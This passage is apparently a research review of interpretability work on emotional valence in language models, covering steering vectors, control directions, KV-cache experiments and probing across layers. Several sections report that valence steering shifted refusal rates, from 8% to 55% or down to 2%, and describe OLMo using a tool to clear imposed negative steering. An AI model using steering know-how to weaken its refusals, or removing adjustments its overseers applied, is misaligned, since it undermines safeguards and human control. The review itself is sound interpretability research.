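To test for a causal effect, they steered 32 of the activities and left the other 32 unchanged. They added an emotion vector to the middle layers, only at the tokens describing a steered activity, and scaled it to half the average norm of the residual stream. They then reran all the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. Under the standard Elo formula, an activity that had won half its comparisons against another would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

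The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Vectors whose readings had correlated more strongly with preference also changed preference more, in the same direction, when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85. General disruption would not raise the scores for some vectors and lower them for others in the predicted order. The correlation is probably somewhat higher than it would be for randomly chosen emotions, because the researchers chose the 35 to include both strongly positive and strongly negative ones.

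The result is consistent with either valence or approval. The lowest-rated activities are harmful, and developers train Claude to avoid harmful tasks. A "hostile" vector might lower an activity's score by making it seem more wrong, even if nothing in the model represented it as unpleasant. The readings and the steering effects would then correlate just as they do here, because both would depend on how harmful the activity seemed. Comparing vectors with similar valence but different moral associations, such as "hostile" and "sad", would help to distinguish these explanations.

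### A vector that only changed the answer

Steering can appear to change a model's judgement when it only changes the words the model is about to produce. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes such a case in a test of logical reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. It always answered "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. That answer was right when "Alice is a friend of Bob" was followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong when "Alice is married to Bob" was followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

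Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activation when it failed from its average activation when it succeeded. When they applied the vector only to the rules the model had failed on, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. When they applied it to 500 questions about rules the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false answers of "contradiction". If the vector had repaired the model's reasoning, the answers that were already correct should have stayed correct.

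The layer they steered was close to the output, where the effect of a vector is nearly the same for every text. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for each possible token, then adding $\alpha v$ changes the scores by

$$(h+\alpha v)W-hW=\alpha vW,$$

which doesn't depend on $h$. A vector that lies along the difference between two answer words therefore adds a fixed bonus to one of them, whatever the question says. Yuan and Vlachos confirmed this in two ways. Adding a constant directly to the scores of the answer words gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tasks. And when they steered only at the final answer token, they got the full improvement, while steering only during the model's written reasoning gave none.

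Weaker steering may have worked better than the main result suggests. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the other rules, but they also list 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at three strengths below the one they selected. If those figures are right, the damage depends on how strong the steering is.

The same problem could affect valence. A difference of means taken just before the reply will include the difference between "Congratulations" and "I'm sorry", so adding it near the output would make congratulations more likely even after a request for a recipe. Asking both "Is this good news?" and "Is this bad news?" would expose this kind of problem. A valence vector should make "yes" more likely for one question and less likely for the other, whereas a vector that favours "yes" makes it more likely for both.

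### Lexical mediation

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, propose that a similar mechanism explains why emotional steering affects behaviour that seems to have little to do with emotion. They computed steering vectors for 27 emotions and combined them into one direction for valence and another for arousal. On neutral prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the valence direction raised the tone of the output by up to 0.75 points or lowered it by up to 0.73, on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering either way also increased arousal.

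Steering along the valence and arousal directions changed how often the model refused requests. On one set of prompts, steering toward negative valence raised the refusal rate from 8% to 55%, and steering toward positive valence lowered it to 2%. The effects of valence were less consistent on other sets, while arousal steering had a clear effect on every set. Steering along random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than about three percentage points.

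Sun and colleagues call their explanation lexical mediation. Words that are common in refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie slightly towards negative valence and low arousal. Words that open helpful answers, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie further towards positive valence. Steering towards negative valence therefore makes refusal words more likely relative to words that open helpful answers, and once the model has written "I can't", it tends to complete the refusal. On this account, the steering can increase refusals without making the model's evaluation of the request more negative.

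To test this, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 such words at their values from the first step of the reply. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. With mild steering towards low arousal, it cut refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%. Steering therefore raised refusals by 3.5 points when the scores were free to change and by 18 points when they were frozen, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the steering effect collapses when these words are frozen. The frozen scores may already have included some of the effect of steering, which would make the 18-point rise hard to interpret. The experiment shows that refusals depend on these words, but not that steering works only through them, and Sun and colleagues say that other mechanisms may also contribute.

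The preference experiment on Claude is harder to explain this way. The model answered with a letter, and each activity appeared under both letters, so a bias towards A or B would cancel out. The researchers also added the vectors to the description of an activity, before the model chose its answer. A valence direction that works only by making "wonderful" or "sorry" more likely would have little effect on this choice.

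### Controls for a steering effect

Each of the following controls tests a different way in which steering could change behaviour without changing valence.

| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | Any change of this size has the effect |
| Random direction that disrupts unrelated output equally | Any equally disruptive change has the effect |
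| Direction computed from shuffled labels | The method gives an effective direction whatever the labels mean |
| Direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has the effect |
| Reversed question | The vector favours one answer, such as "yes" |
| Task that should not change | The vector affects much more than valence |

The second control is needed because two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure disruption by the divergence $\kappa$ between the model's predictions with and without steering, on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. For a small vector $cv$,

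$$\kappa\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Most random directions barely affect the predictions, so a learned direction of the same length can easily do more. The experimenter can adjust $c$ for each direction until $\kappa$ is the same for all of them. Any remaining advantage of the learned direction then comes from where it points.

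Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three of these controls on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, but not valence. Raj chose the layer and strength for each direction on one set of questions, then measured its effect on new questions without further adjustment. Across the resulting 109 settings, the learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Raj compared the learned direction in each setting with 20 directions of each control type. The last column below gives the share of settings in which the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

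| Control | Average effect | Learned direction clearly stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.1 points | 96% of settings |
| Same disruption | 0.3 points | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72.5% |

Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, as the last column shows, although the averages make every control look ineffective. The reason is in how they are constructed. Experimenters take the difference within each pair of texts, reverse its sign at random, average the results and rescale the vector to the original length. If the pairs are perfectly matched, every difference is exactly $2a$, where $a$ is the valence direction, so any shuffled average is a multiple of $a$. Rescaling it gives either the real direction or its exact reverse, unless the signs balance and leave nothing to rescale. The effects of these two directions cancel on average, but each is as large as the effect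 under study, so this control becomes less informative as the texts are matched more closely.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, comparing it with 320 random directions and 320 shuffled directions, matched for disruption. No random direction had as large an effect, but four shuffled directions did, which was enough to fail the strict test set in advance. All four had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the learned direction, so they were close to copies of it. Of the shuffled directions, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5, and the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. The random directions had cosines with a standard deviation of only 0.014, so nearly all of them were unrelated to the learned direction, which makes them an easy comparison.

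If a vector does no better than one made from shuffled labels, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the cosines. In Yuan and Vlachos's audit, a vector from shuffled labels "repaired" the model as completely as the original did. The activations differed mostly along the direction between the two answers, so the shuffled vector pointed along it too. Random vectors had no effect, so a researcher who used only those as controls would have concluded that the repair was specific to the original vector.

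Raj also measured how much steering along one behaviour's direction changed the other six. At a fixed strength, the average change was 3.6 percentage points near the middle of the models and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at other depths. The cosine between two directions helped predict whether steering along one would raise or lower the other behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.29, but not how large the change would be. For valence, suitable comparisons would be directions for coherent concepts, such as formality or the past tense, that should not make news seem better.

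Finally, steering should leave performance on unrelated tasks unchanged. Raj chose steering strengths that did little damage to scores on three general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection still fell by an average of 10 points. Success on multiple-choice questions also didn't always carry over to written answers. When a separate model rated the written answers for hallucination from 0 to 4, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. An experimenter who had steered only towards hallucination could have mistaken this rise for the intended effect.

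### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how well an intervention changes one attribute of an entity and how well it preserves the others. It uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, to find where Llama 2 7B represents a city's continent, an experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the activations thought to encode the continent with those from a text about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but with the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

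Each kind of success has its own score:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Cause} &= \text{share of patches that give the target attribute its new value}\\
\text{Iso} &= \text{average share of patches that leave each other attribute unchanged}\\
\text{Disentangle} &= \tfrac12(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}).
\end{aligned}$$

The combined score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. A patch that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would average 50% (100% Cause, 0% Iso), as would a patch that did nothing (0% Cause, 100% Iso), so the combined score is informative only when it is well above 50%. Huang and colleagues found that replacing the entire activation at the end of the city's name scored about 40%. Distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues had used for sentiment, scored about 57%. Training it to preserve the other attributes as well gave the best results, 60.1% on new entities,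 including cities, and 65.6% on new prompts.

Ordinary distributed alignment search trains only for the target attribute, and patching the continent with it also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Adding the second aim, leaving other attributes unchanged, reduced this interference. Every supervised method still had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated.

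An experimenter could score valence in the same way, by patching the valence of a text about a happy wedding into a text about a sad funeral. The Cause score would measure how often the model then described the funeral as having gone well. The Iso score would measure how often it still correctly reported that the event was a funeral, who had died and when. The experiment should also include approval as an attribute. If valence and approval behaved like country and language, the result would support Harding's suggestion that there may be no fact about which of two entangled properties a model represents.

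### A patch can activate an unused pathway

A patch along a direction can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. From a number $x$ it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and then the output

$$0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

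The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

In a run with input 1, the hidden values are $(1,0,1)$. We patch in the reading from a run with input 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third hidden value, the one that determines the output in both unpatched runs. The two readings differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ and the hidden values become $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third value. The patch changes the output only through the second hidden value, even though the readings differ only because of the first.

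The skewed direction for weddings and funerals, $(3.6, 2)$ with topic first and valence second, behaves similarly. Suppose an experimenter patches along it from a happy wedding, $(3,1)$, into a sad wedding, $(3,-1)$. The readings differ only because valence differs, but the patch adds about 0.85 to topic and 0.47 to valence. If the model's reply depended on topic alone, the patch would still change it, even though the two texts have the same topic. Matched pairs therefore don't prevent a patch from changing topic if the direction itself contains topic.

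Makelov and colleagues found a comparable case in GPT-2. In each text, two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop, John gives something to somebody, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. The model keeps track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this order in the small network that follows attention in layer 8. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the network's entire activation slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the network's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

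A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Its effect was 140.7% before Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part and 127.5% afterwards. An effect above 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Earlier work had also traced the information about name order to the residual stream at that point, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion. Tigges and colleagues patched in the residual stream, which makes their sentiment results more trustworthy, though they acknowledged that distributed alignment search might overfit one dataset or produce unusual activations.

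Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in ways that do not affect the next step of the computation, and a direction that includes some of this variation can still describe the model faithfully. They argue that the proposed check would reject even the tiny network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees is genuine. Patching that value from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after they remove the disconnected part of the direction.

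That calculation depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues apply the shortened vector without rescaling it. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one. With the vector rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. They write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes the discrepancy. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then passes as well, because the network has only one output and only one direction can affect it. This tiny network is therefore poor evidence for or against the check.

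Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The patch inside the layer 8 network changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report that their own successful searches reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

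Both sides accept that the patch affects the output, but they disagree about whether this is evidence of how the model works when nobody intervenes. A claim that a model uses valence is about its ordinary runs, so a successful patch needs supporting evidence from those runs. The parts of the direction that later layers can read should differ between good and bad news before any patching, and removing them should make the model worse at telling the two apart.

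### How flexible may the search be?

All of the methods above look for valence along straight directions. A model might store it in a more complicated way, which a researcher could search for with a more flexible function. The function would convert activations into a set of variables, one of them valence, and convert them back after the researcher changed valence. If the model then behaved as predicted, the researcher would conclude that it computes with valence. This reasoning is an instance of causal abstraction, in which a simple algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

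Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the function that maps activations to variables is unrestricted. When they used nonlinear functions, interventions on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced the predicted result over 80% of the time. A sufficiently flexible function can itself compute what the researcher attributes to the model. For example, it could recognise from the activations that a text contains "rejected" and replace them with the activations for "accepted". The model would then respond with congratulation instead of sympathy, but the representation of valence would be in the function.

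Searching only for straight directions avoids this problem but misses anything stored in another form. A researcher who wants a more flexible search can also run it on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds "valence" there almost as easily, its success on the trained model is not evidence that training produced that variable.

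## Does valence still matter when the visible text is the same?

A model steered towards negative valence writes gloomier text, and that text becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. Suppose a researcher steers a model while it describes a room, turns the steering off, and asks whether it would like to stay there. If the model declines, it may be because its own description contains the word "suffocating". An unsteered model given the same description might decline too. Berg and Kaiser designed an experiment to separate the effect of the words from any effect of the internal state that produced them.

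### What a model stores besides the text

In each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's activation. For a new token with query $q$, the weight on an earlier token $i$ with key $k_i$ is proportional to $e^{q\cdot k_i}$, leaving out a scaling constant. Attention then averages the values $v_i$ with these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the new token's residual stream. A token's key thus determines how much attention it receives, and its value determines what it passes on. The model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

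The text normally fully determines the cache, but steering can make two caches differ even when the text is identical. If an experimenter adds a vector after layer 32 of 64 while the model processes a sentence, the keys and values for that sentence change in layers 33 to 64 and stay changed after the steering stops.

A cache can carry a behavioural tendency. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped caches between models and copies fine-tuned on narrow tasks. With the cache from a copy trained to answer in German, the original model mostly answered in German. A copy of Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original gave none by itself, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the copy's cache. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer.

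A cache can also retain the effects of steering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept while it processed a fixed exchange, then turned the steering off and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. When the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, its late layers identified "death" 89% of the time in the best setup but never "cats" or "bread".

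The trace may often contain less than the original steering did. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models steered only during the prompt detected an injection about as often as models steered throughout, but named the concept far less often when the injection was in later layers. Steering can also simply damage the cache. *Improving Activation Steering* reports that models reuse steered tokens in later turns and gradually lose coherence. An experiment on valence must therefore show that the cache contains more than a sign that something odd happened.

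### Two zones with meaningless names

Berg and Kaiser built a valence vector for each of seven open models. They subtracted the average activation for 224 short passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread from the average for 224 passages about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity. They then projected out the main directions of variation in neutral passages. Each session has four steps:

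1. The experimenters draw two labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and randomly choose one as the steered zone.
2. They tell the model that it is in one of the zones and ask for a few sentences about its present experience there. The model visits each zone six times.
3. They add the valence vector at the middle layer during every turn about the steered zone, and add nothing during the other turns.
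4. They turn the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

The dose $d$ runs from −1 to 1. A full dose is the strongest at which the model still wrote coherent text, provided a check showed that the text had shifted as intended. In OLMo-2-32B, the model studied most closely, positive steering produced a zone with birdsong and a babbling brook, while negative steering produced one with flickering lights and an oppressive silence.

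For a cache $c$, let $p_S(c)$ and $p_U(c)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the names of the steered and unsteered zones. The choice margin is

$$m(c)=\log p_S(c)-\log p_U(c).$$

A margin of 0 means the model has no preference, and a margin of 1 means it favours the steered zone by about 2.7 to 1.

Berg and Kaiser computed this margin twice for each session. The original cache contains the keys and values from the steered turns. To get an unsteered cache, they ran the finished transcript through the model again without steering. The original margin then splits into two parts:

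$$m(c_{\text{orig}})=\underbrace{m(c_{\text{uns}})}_{\text{text}}+\underbrace{m(c_{\text{orig}})-m(c_{\text{uns}})}_{\text{hidden state}}.$$

Over 300 sessions with OLMo, the words alone made the model favour a positively steered zone, and the original cache strengthened the preference. Both effects grew with the steering dose. In a further test, the experimenters reprocessed the transcripts with the steering reversed, which could reverse the model's preference even when the text described the zone in positive terms.

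### Text written without steering

The first design leaves open whether the hidden effect depends on the steered text. A model might, for instance, prefer a zone where the mood of the text matches the state stored in the cache. In the stricter design, the model therefore writes all 12 passages without steering. The experimenters process that one transcript at several doses, adding the vector only during turns about the steered zone, and measure

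$$\Delta m(d)=m(c_{\text{steer}}(d))-m(c_{\text{uns}}).$$

In one published session, the model described Zone W6 as a warm room with tapestries and a fire, and Zone H0 as bright and sterile. The margin in favour of W6 was 1.78 without steering, or odds of about 6 to 1. With a full positive dose of steering during the W6 turns, it was 3.53, or about 34 to 1. The model would probably have chosen W6 anyway, because its description was more inviting. Subtracting the unsteered margin removes that advantage and leaves 1.75 as the effect of the hidden state.

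Across 160 sessions with OLMo, the effect rose steadily with the dose and was about as large as in the first design. When the researchers ran both designs with the same code on all seven models, the estimates differed detectably in only three of them, by 11% to 16% of the effect. Most of the hidden effect therefore does not depend on text written under steering.

### Results by model

The effect was robust in five of the seven models. In the other two, it depended on whether the researchers asked where the model would like to continue or which zone it would prefer to avoid. The table also shows the size of a full dose relative to a typical activation, and whether the model could still repeat a passage word for word.

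| Model | Full dose | "Continue" question | "Avoid" question | Recall at high doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | clear effect | reverses, and is larger | stable |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | clear effect | reverses, and is larger | stable |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | clear effect | reverses | stable |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 70% | clear effect | reverses | falls |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | clear effect | reverses | stable |
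| Qwen3-32B | 30% | no robust effect | effect appears | stable |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15% | no robust effect | combined effect shrinks at the largest doses | falls |

Like the paired questions about good and bad news, the reversal tests for a bias, here towards naming whichever zone steering made more prominent. Let $b$ be this bias and $v$ the value that the model assigns to the steered zone. The margin is then $b+v$ for "continue" and $b-v$ for "avoid", and half the difference between them is

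$$\tfrac12\left[(b+v)-(b-v)\right]=v.$$

In all seven models, the valence direction had a stronger effect on this combined measure than any of 24 random directions. The calculation assumes that the bias is the same for both questions. In Qwen3-32B, the whole effect came from the "avoid" question, so under this assumption bias and value would have to cancel almost exactly on the "continue" question. A simpler explanation is that this model uses the stored information only for the "avoid" question.

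### Could something other than valence in the cache explain the choice?

The idea that steering only marks a zone as odd explains the five clear cases poorly. Doses of 1 and −1 add vectors of the same length, so both should look equally odd, yet they move the choice in opposite directions. Gemma fits this explanation better, because it tended to avoid whichever zone the experimenters had steered.

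Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. For a harder comparison, Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and added them at the same strength. In the five models with a clear effect, these directions changed the choice less than the valence direction did. Some of them made the steered zone less attractive whether the experimenters added or subtracted them.

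The researchers also checked that each concept direction did what its name suggests, for example by asking whether the model's surroundings were indoor or outdoor. All three directions worked with both signs in OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B. In Llama, the answer moved the wrong way in three of the six tests, including both tests of the indoor–outdoor direction, so the comparison is weaker evidence for that model.

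Large doses could also push activations to values that no text would produce, so the researchers weakened the steering to as little as one thirty-second of a full dose in OLMo, Qwen3-14B and Llama, and still detected an effect. In OLMo, that dose changes the activation at each steered token by about 1% of its typical size.

The word-for-word recall test checks whether steering damaged the model's memory of one zone. Recall stayed accurate in five models, but this doesn't establish Berg and Kaiser's conclusion that the cache stores emotional and factual content separately. Steering at the middle layer leaves the keys and values of all earlier layers unchanged, so a model might copy a passage from those alone, even if steering altered how later layers represent its meaning. A question such as "Was the room warm or cold?" would better test whether steering changed the model's memory of the room.

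Another experiment removed the descriptions, which makes it less likely that steering changes the choice by altering the model's memory of them. Each turn contained only a statement that the model was in a zone and an empty reply. The valence direction still moved the choice more than any of the 24 random directions in every model except Gemma, which also responded strongly to random directions. Steering seems to attach something to the zone's name even when there is no description to reinterpret.

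The cache stores this differently in different models. The researchers combined keys from a steered cache with values from an unsteered one, and the reverse. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama and values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo. This means steering mainly changed how strongly later tokens attended to earlier ones in Llama, and mainly changed the information passed through that attention in Qwen3-14B.

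### Whose state does the cache record?

In these experiments the model visits the zones, so a preference for the positively steered zone could reflect a record of its own state there. To test this, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts in the third person, with someone named Maya making the visits, and steered only the passages describing her visits. They then asked the model to choose a zone for itself. Steering Maya's visits had 1.08 times the effect of steering the model's own visits in OLMo, 1.01 times in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times in Llama.

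These ratios vary with the wording, from 0.64 to 1.22 across the alternative questions, and no model consistently gave more weight to its own visits. When the model and Maya both visited zones in one conversation, the model's own visits counted for more, with ratios of 0.88 in OLMo and 0.80 in Qwen2.5-32B. But when the model predicted Maya's choice, her visits counted for more. In OLMo, random directions also had a larger effect when the steered visits were the chooser's, so the model seems to give the chooser's visits more weight in general.

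The model also predicted which zone a third person, Sam, would choose. Steering changed this prediction at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. Sam had never been to either zone, so the cache seems to record that a zone is good or bad, and the model applies this to anyone who has to choose. This is compatible with a representation of valence, but it is poor evidence that the valence belongs to the model.

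Research on Claude gives similar results. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but the same representations applied to users, the AI assistant and invented characters. They found no convincing lasting record of a character's emotion in the activations, and suggested that any such record might be nonlinear or stored in the keys and values. Berg and Kaiser found a lasting trace in the cache, though it seems to concern a place more than a character.

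### When the effect appears in training

Berg and Kaiser gave the same transcripts to four released versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It was small after training on example replies and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The valence direction itself hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the base model's vector and the final model's.

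Berg and Kaiser conclude that preference training connected an existing representation of valence to choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reaches a similar conclusion using mazes with no emotional content. Training with rewards and punishments drew on a representation the base model already had of how well the system was doing relative to its goals.

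The effect of the visible text was also small in the base model and grew at the same stages. A base model may be bad at answering questions about preference whatever information it has. Preference training might also make choices more decisive in general, which would increase both effects without creating a special link to valence. Repeating the test with the concept directions at each stage would help test these explanations, since a general change should strengthen their effects too.

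### Removing negative steering

In a separate experiment, the researchers exposed OLMo to steering as an unexplained "adjustment", then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. When they imposed negative steering, the model cleared it on about 35% of turns at full dose and 21% at half dose. It cleared positive steering on 4% to 5% of turns and random steering on about 7%.

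The model did not choose positive steering in the same way. It applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations after a full positive dose and in 10% after no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This experiment lacks the main strength of the zone experiments. The model was still being steered when it decided whether to clear the steering, and it could still see any text it had written under steering. Negative steering might make the model more likely to write "reset" through lexical mediation, as it may do with refusals, without the model evaluating the state.

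### What the steering vector contains

The fixed-text design rules out the visible words as the cause of the effect, but it can't show that the cause is valence. If the positive and negative passages also differed in topic, steering writes that topic difference into the cache too. A model that preferred one topic would then show a graded effect that reverses with the sign of the dose and with the "avoid" question, even if valence had no influence on its choice.

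Berg and Kaiser's published examples suggest some overlap in topic, since kitchens and full inboxes appear in both positive and negative passages. But the events differ: in the positive passages, code compiles at the first attempt and a pipe stops leaking, while in the negative ones a password fails four times and another driver takes the last parking space. Berg and Kaiser do not describe matching the passages by situation, and projecting out neutral variation may not correct for these differences. The indoor–outdoor direction is a useful test of one possible difference in setting, because positive steering led OLMo to describe woodland. Other differences remain untested.

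A stronger test would use a valence vector built from counterfactual pairs, such as the same password failing and working. The researchers could also build a topic direction from the same texts, such as kitchens minus offices with the outcomes balanced, and add it to the cache at the same strength. If the valence vector still shifted the model's choice and the topic direction did not, topic would be a much less plausible explanation for the effect.

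## What do differences between layers show?

Researchers sometimes argue that two variables are separate because their signals peak at different depths in a model. They reason that a valence signal that was only a by-product of topic or wording should rise and fall with those signals from layer to layer. Keeman took the detection of emotion in earlier layers and its categorisation in later ones as signs of two mechanisms, and Venkatesh reported an earlier peak for bad news than for good.

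The wedding and funeral sample, in which topic predicts valence 80% of the time, shows how this works. Suppose a valence probe detects only topic, and gets the topic right for a share $T$ of the texts at some layer, with mistakes equally common for every kind of text. Its accuracy on valence is then

$$A = 0.8\,T + 0.2\,(1-T) = 0.2 + 0.6\,T.$$

If $T$ climbs from 50% to 100% over the first ten layers and stays there, $A$ climbs from 50% to 80% and stays there. If valence accuracy then rises to 90% at layer 20, that topic label can't explain the rise.

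### Single and double dissociation

This kind of argument comes from neuropsychology, where researchers infer how the mind is organised from the effects of brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, damage to a second area impairs the other ability and spares the first. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension.

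The usual objection to a single dissociation is that one graded process can produce it. Suppose speaking and understanding use the same resource, but speaking needs eight units of it and understanding needs four. Damage that reduces the supply from ten units to six will stop a patient speaking but not understanding. No amount of damage to this resource would produce the reverse.

A probe might find topic at layer 3 and valence at layer 12 because valence takes more of the same processing. A model combines words gradually, and one word such as "funeral" can reveal the topic, while valence may depend on the whole sentence. Layer 12 might instead represent a finer topic, such as family reconciliations, which happens to predict valence better than "funeral" does.

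In a double dissociation, valence becomes easier to decode from one layer to another while topic becomes harder. This rules out the explanation that one variable just needs more processing, but it doesn't prove that the language model has two separate mechanisms. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports that a memory model with no separate verbal and spatial parts reproduced both a single and a double dissociation from experiments on people. *Systemic neuropsychology* also notes that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks.

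*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to the direction of language models' activations with changes of matched size to their length. Changing the length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the direction, but changing the direction damaged general prediction far more. Because direction and length are properties of the same vector, this result similarly suggests that two properties can have separable effects without belonging to separate parts of the model. A claim that valence is separable needs only this weaker kind of independence.

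### Decoding, intervention and first computation

"The layer where a model represents valence" can mean the layer where a probe decodes valence, the layer where an intervention on valence changes the output, or the layer where the model first computes valence. These can be three different layers.

A probe may find valence at layer 20 that layer 5 wrote into the residual stream, so decoding doesn't reliably show where the model first computes it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore examines what each attention step and each MLP adds, separately from what the stream already contains. An addition may repeat information already in the stream, so the method also compares the stream immediately before and after each addition.

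The layers where probes decode a variable well can also differ from the layers where intervening on it has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of vision models that count objects, activations for the objects affected the predicted count even though probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well from the same positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

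Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found a similar gap for emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which processes text, sound and images, probes worked best at layer 27, the last layer, and steering worked best at layer 20. They report that steering was about 26 times as strong in the better region, but they compared steering four layers there together with steering layer 27 alone. Steering the four layers raised the probability that a separate classifier gave to joy by 55 percentage points, and steering layer 27 raised it by 2. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 15 points, with a confidence interval that overlapped the one for layer 27. Much of the 26-fold gap may therefore come from steering more layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the effect of steering happiness at one layer faded within a few layers, but steering a range of layers produced an effect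 that lasted to the output.

No general rule connects the best layer for decoding with the best layer for steering. In MiniCPM-o, another of Wang and colleagues' models, the order was reversed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models and found a rank correlation of 0.004 in one setup and 0.64 in another.

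### Does locating a fact show where to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the related assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned.

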